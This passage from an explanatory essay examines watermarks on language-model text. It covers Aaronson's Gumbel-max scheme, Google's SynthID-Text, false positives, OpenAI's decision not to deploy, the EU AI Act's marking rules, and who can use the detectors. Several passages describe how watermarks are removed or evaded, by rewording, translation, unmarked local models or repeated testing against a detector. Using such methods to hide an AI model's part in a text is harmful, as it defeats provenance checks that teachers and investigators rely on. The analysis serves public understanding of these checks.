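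The result can't be transferred directly to Aaronson's watermark. A forced token carries no evidence under either scheme, so a Gumbel-max watermark would also be hard to detect in highly predictable code. When more than one token is possible, though, Gumbel-max lets the key determine the token completely, while SynthID-Text leaves part of the choice to chance. The detector was also basic, averaging the scores without giving more weight to high-entropy tokens. It missed most of the marked prose at 200 tokens too, so the figures for code may understate what a better detector could find.

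### What a positive result means

A high score is evidence that a particular model produced the wording, but someone else may have supplied the ideas. If a person writes an essay in Ukrainian and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole translation is watermarked. A human draft that a model has edited can also carry the mark. Nemecek and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. The calculated false-positive rate excludes these cases because it applies only to text with no watermark, and there is little published data on how often edited drafts are flagged.

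A teacher would need to know whether the rules allowed AI translation or editing before treating a positive result as proof of cheating. The watermark can also show that a student followed the rules. A commenter on Aaronson's blog described plans at Claremont Graduate University to have students use only the university's own model for programming and research assignments, with a Gumbel watermark to confirm that they had.

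A low score proves much less. The passage may be too short or too predictable, or it may come from a model with a different key or no watermark. Rewording also weakens the mark. Lattimore's detector therefore returns only "watermarked" or "unknown".

### Whether any watermark can be foolproof

Zhang, Barak and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a determined enough attacker can remove any watermark that doesn't reduce the quality of the text. The attacker must be able to produce altered versions of a text and judge whether they are still good. After enough changes, the text is practically a fresh sample from all the good answers, so it no longer has any connection to the key. Aaronson considers the assumptions plausible and concludes that no text watermark will be foolproof.

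Two readers of his blog questioned them. Alex Selby doubted that a series of small changes could always lead from one good text to every other, because some might require a complete rewrite. DavidM pointed out that the number of changes needed might be comparable to the number of good texts. For a passage of a few hundred tokens that number can be astronomical, so an attack that counts as efficient in the theorem could be impossible to carry out. The theorem doesn't show that watermarks are always easy to remove, and these objections weaken its practical force, but they don't show that any existing watermark is hard to remove.

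Aaronson hopes that watermarks in the meaning of a text will be harder to remove than watermarks in its exact words. In 2022 he proposed something similar for images, which was to mark the concepts from which OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made a picture, because marks in the pixels were too easy to erase. In 2026 he wrote that recent methods of "semantic watermarking" for text seemed to work, although they had no theoretical guarantees.

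Selby replied that the method Aaronson had linked to was only partly semantic. It uses the meaning of the preceding text as context but still marks individual tokens, so rewording could still damage the watermark. Selby thought a fully semantic watermark might keep a strictly controlled false-positive rate, but expected it either to need more computing power or to alter the model's probabilities slightly. Sander and colleagues left semantic watermarks out of their comparison because these watermarks require an additional model to represent the meaning of the text, which makes them harder to deploy.

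## Deciding whether to deploy the watermark

Aaronson said in the 2022 lecture that enough effort would defeat the watermark, but his case for deploying it doesn't depend on stopping determined cheats. He later told Filan that he wanted to make it "harder" to hide GPT's part in a text. People often cheat to save work, so some won't bother to disguise the result. If a watermark has almost no downside, it is worth having even if it catches only the careless.

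Aaronson's watermark is technically easy to deploy. It doesn't change the neural network, and Anthropic reports that its own watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens for customers to pay for. One of Aaronson's readers noted in 2026 that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, now offers the Gumbel-max watermark as a start-up option. The main concern at OpenAI was commercial, because customers who dislike a watermark can switch to a company that doesn't use one.

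### Why companies would have to act together

At the lecture, someone asked what would happen to safety measures that cut into profits. Aaronson shared the worry but thought big internet companies could agree on minimal standards. His example was robots.txt, a file website owners can use to ask search engines not to index their pages. The major search engines follow these requests. He said that if someone could show that watermarking worked, was cheap and did no harm to the output, it might "just become an industry standard" that every company wanting to look responsible would adopt.

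The comparison with robots.txt understates what a company could lose by watermarking. A search engine that respects robots.txt loses some pages that few of its users will miss, but a chatbot company that marks its text gives customers who want to hide their chatbot use a reason to switch to a rival that doesn't. Each company may therefore do better without a watermark whatever the others do, even if they would all prefer universal watermarking to none. In 2026 Aaronson called this a "collective-action problem" and said he had hoped that a law would solve it.

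He had allowed for that outcome in 2022. Some safety measures, he said, make sense only while a few companies are years ahead of everyone else and all agree to be responsible. If that broke down, the measures would become harder and perhaps impossible, at least without government regulation. This was already happening with images, as people used an open model, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused to make.

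Open models also limit what regulation can do. Alex Selby, commenting on Aaronson's blog, pointed out that complete enforcement would have to cover every model in the world, including modified copies on people's own computers. Even a fairly weak model can reword a strong model's essay, so there will be too many models capable of this to control. Another reader, Thomas Larsson, asked why anyone would pay an American company for watermarked text when they could run a Chinese open model at home for the price of hardware and electricity. Aaronson's argument about careless users still holds, because many cheats won't bother to set up a local model, but it gets weaker as free models get better and easier to run.

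### Why OpenAI declined

When Filan interviewed Aaronson in 2023, OpenAI was "still weighing the pros and cons" of the watermark. According to Aaronson, the leadership later decided against it, mostly because they feared that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competing model without a watermark.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that, in a survey for OpenAI, people worldwide had supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

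We can't tell from these answers how many customers OpenAI would have lost, because people often say they will use a product less and then carry on as before. Users may also have feared false accusations partly because classifiers were the only AI detectors most of them had come across. And the 30 percent were asked about a watermark that a rival lacked. Their answer is a good reason for a company not to go first, but it doesn't count against a rule that applies to every company at once.

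OpenAI didn't mention customers in its public explanation, also from August 2024. It said that people could easily get around the watermark, for example by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and that the watermark might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

People can evade the watermark, as Aaronson conceded from the start. That counts against deploying it only if the watermark does some harm that outweighs the benefit of catching careless users. One such harm would be false reassurance, if teachers or editors began to assume that text without a watermark was written by a person.

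The worry about non-native speakers is more serious. If a student writes an essay and has a chatbot translate it, the translation really does carry the watermark, so the detector is correct to flag it. A native speaker with the same ideas wouldn't need a translator and would have nothing to explain. OpenAI couldn't fix this with better statistics, because it depends on what schools do with a positive result. But leaving out the watermark doesn't protect these students either. Their teachers can still use classifiers, whose error rates are harder to establish and may be worse for this group.

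Aaronson's account and OpenAI's statement can both be true. Aaronson worked at OpenAI and discussed the question with the people involved, but he also wanted his own scheme to succeed. He has said that the risk to the product was the main worry but not the only one.

### Signatures by human authors

The essay *Watermarking considered overrated?* objects to the whole project on different grounds. It argues that readers usually care less about which program produced a text than about whether the named author stands behind it, which a digital signature can show. The author signs the text with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and the text is unchanged. This works however the author wrote the text, and it doesn't require any AI company to cooperate.

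Signatures work better than a watermark against impersonation, one of the three misuses that worried Aaronson. If a blogger signs everything, a forged comment in the blogger's style will lack the signature, whether a troll or GPT wrote it. A watermark would expose only forgeries made with a watermarked model.

Signatures do much less about the other two problems, cheating and propaganda. A student who wants credit for a chatbot's essay will sign it, so the signature doesn't show the teacher who did the work. A propagandist can create a thousand keys as easily as a thousand accounts, so signatures would help only if somebody tied each key to a real person, which would end anonymous comment. A missing signature also means nothing until a great many people sign what they write, whereas a few large companies could watermark a large share of the world's AI text.

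Aaronson liked a similar idea for the opposite problem, in which someone invents an offensive passage and attributes it to GPT. He suggested to Filan that OpenAI could offer a permanent link to an authorised copy of a conversation, so that users could prove what the model had written. That would amount to OpenAI signing its own text. It works because these users, unlike cheating students, want to prove where the text came from.

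### From California to the European Union

A student at the 2022 lecture asked Aaronson whether OpenAI could delay the watermark until May 2026, "just until after I graduate". OpenAI did not deploy it before then.

Google was the first large company to watermark its text. It put SynthID-Text into Gemini without being legally required to, and it also released the code, as InfoQ (2026) notes. This showed that a company could watermark its text without its competitors doing the same, but it didn't create the industry standard Aaronson had hoped for. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic followed until European law required it.

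Aaronson had expected California to act first. The state did decide to require watermarks in AI-generated audiovisual material, but Aaronson writes that it exempted text "for some reason". A chatbot company could therefore still attract customers by leaving its text unmarked.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their output, including text, identifiable by machine. The rules came into force on 2 August 2026, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, with a transition period for systems already on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. Around 190 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of July, according to *Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026).

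The Code also covers visible labels. According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, signatories commit to showing readers a standard icon and saying whether AI created or altered the content. But the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. That seems to exempt a student writing an essay at home, so the hidden watermark is the only part of the scheme likely to reach a teacher.

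The law removes most of the disadvantage of deploying a watermark first in the EU, because every provider serving that market has the same duty. It doesn't have this effect outside the EU, where Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, including text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic says it applies the watermark everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region, and that it will keep looking at other approaches.

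By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before the August deadline. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that discard unlikely tokens before the next token is chosen. Developers could therefore weaken the watermark on those models, though the document includes no such warning for the newest ones.

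OpenAI announced its plan on 5 October, describing text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the plan covers text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, only in the EU. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models could switch the watermark on immediately, but they don't have to. Rijo wrote on 6 October that ChatGPT and Codex would follow within weeks, which meant October or November. There seems to have been no prominent announcement of a launch, so it is unclear whether it has happened.

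This is close to the least that a company worried about its customers would do. But it also fits OpenAI's stated doubts about the technology, so it doesn't prove that Aaronson was right about the company's motives. It shows that OpenAI thinks it can limit a watermark by region, which Anthropic said in August it couldn't yet do durably. The ChatGPT essays that students submit to Aaronson's colleagues in Texas will normally remain unmarked.

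His 2022 prediction was therefore half right. Watermarking did turn out to be cheap, but that didn't make it a standard. Most of the industry acted only when a government forced it to, which was the alternative he had mentioned. He wrote "Thanks, EU!" in his August 2026 post on the subject.

### Who can use the detectors

In that post, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to check a text for Claude's watermark. That hadn't happened by December.

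| Company | Text with a watermark | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text | By application, and Google rarely grants it, by Aaronson's account |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Private preview for eligible organisations |
| OpenAI | Planned for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, optional for developers | Researchers first |

Aaronson complained in his October 2025 talk that Google had been "stingy" with access, and in August 2026 he still described it as heavily restricted. Google has published code, but nobody can use it to detect Gemini's watermark without Gemini's key.

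Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations can apply to use Anthropic's detector, as can European civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own output. A university could therefore get access, but an individual teacher has no obvious way to do so. Anthropic says it plans to let more people use the detector over time. OpenAI already lets the public check whether images and audio came from its models (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), but has withheld the equivalent for text.

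Filan asked Aaronson whether OpenAI could publish the key. Anyone could then check a text without going through OpenAI, but a cheat could also check whether a draft still carried the watermark. Filan added that a hostile company could build an abusive chatbot, put OpenAI's watermark on its text and blame OpenAI. Running the detector on OpenAI's own server would keep the key secret and make forgery much harder. A cheat could still test each new draft, unless OpenAI limited who could use the detector and how often.

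Secrecy creates a problem of trust. If police ask OpenAI whether its model wrote a letter that helped terrorists, they have to believe the answer, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying no. Aaronson told Filan that the ideal scheme would have a public key for checking the watermark and a private key for inserting it, but he didn't know how to build one.

Restricting access to the detector matters more for some misuses than others. A few journalists and researchers with access can expose a propaganda campaign publicly, so other people don't need the detector. Impersonation cases may go to the police, who can apply to Anthropic. But cheating happens in small amounts in hundreds of thousands of classrooms, and a watermark discourages a student only if the student thinks the teacher might check. Aaronson says colleagues have been "begging" him for a way to check, but for now they have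 to rely on classifiers such as Pangram.

Teachers would also need more than one detector. Each company has its own key, so an essay that passes Anthropic's check could still have come from Gemini. As Selby noted, every additional check adds another chance of a false positive. At one in 10,000 per detector, three detectors would wrongly flag about three honest essays in 10,000, which is manageable, but a hundred would flag about one in a hundred. If every small provider had its own watermark, teachers would need either stricter thresholds, and therefore longer essays, or a shared system, which no company has offered.

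### Whether users left

iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first announcement set off a debate among Claude's users, and that Anthropic later published a fuller explanation. Lawson, who asked readers of an AI newsletter about the watermarking, called the reaction "genuinely split".

Some of the objections had little to do with cheating. Gruber complained about the prose, but he also found it offensive that anything except his own needs should influence text written for him. A commenter on Aaronson's blog replied that companies already shape a model's answers in many other ways, from the choice of training data to the filters on its output. Another commenter expected companies to eventually hide user IDs in the watermark, whatever they promise now. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a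 user. But the suspicion isn't technically absurd, since Aaronson agreed in the same discussion that a watermark could carry the name of the model and perhaps a few more bits of information.

A third reader thought that most people who hate watermarks simply want to pass off AI text as their own, and guessed that 80 percent of users want to do this. If the guess were roughly right, OpenAI would have had good reason to fear losing customers, and those customers would have been the people the watermark was meant to inconvenience.

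These reactions don't show how many people left. Outside the EU, Claude's text has had a watermark since August and ChatGPT's normally hasn't, which is the situation in OpenAI's survey with the roles reversed. Even if Claude's usage fell, it would be hard to tell whether the watermark was the reason, since people also switch chatbots over price or for a better model.

Steady usage of Gemini also wouldn't show that OpenAI was wrong to worry about losing customers. OpenAI was worried about a watermark that would get its customers caught, and students had little reason to avoid Gemini's watermark while Google limited its detector to a few approved applicants. Opening the detectors to every teacher would make watermarks far more useful against cheating, but it would also give students a much stronger reason to choose an unmarked model. The EU has dealt with the coordination problem for marking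 text in its own market, but the first company to offer detection to everyone could still lose customers.
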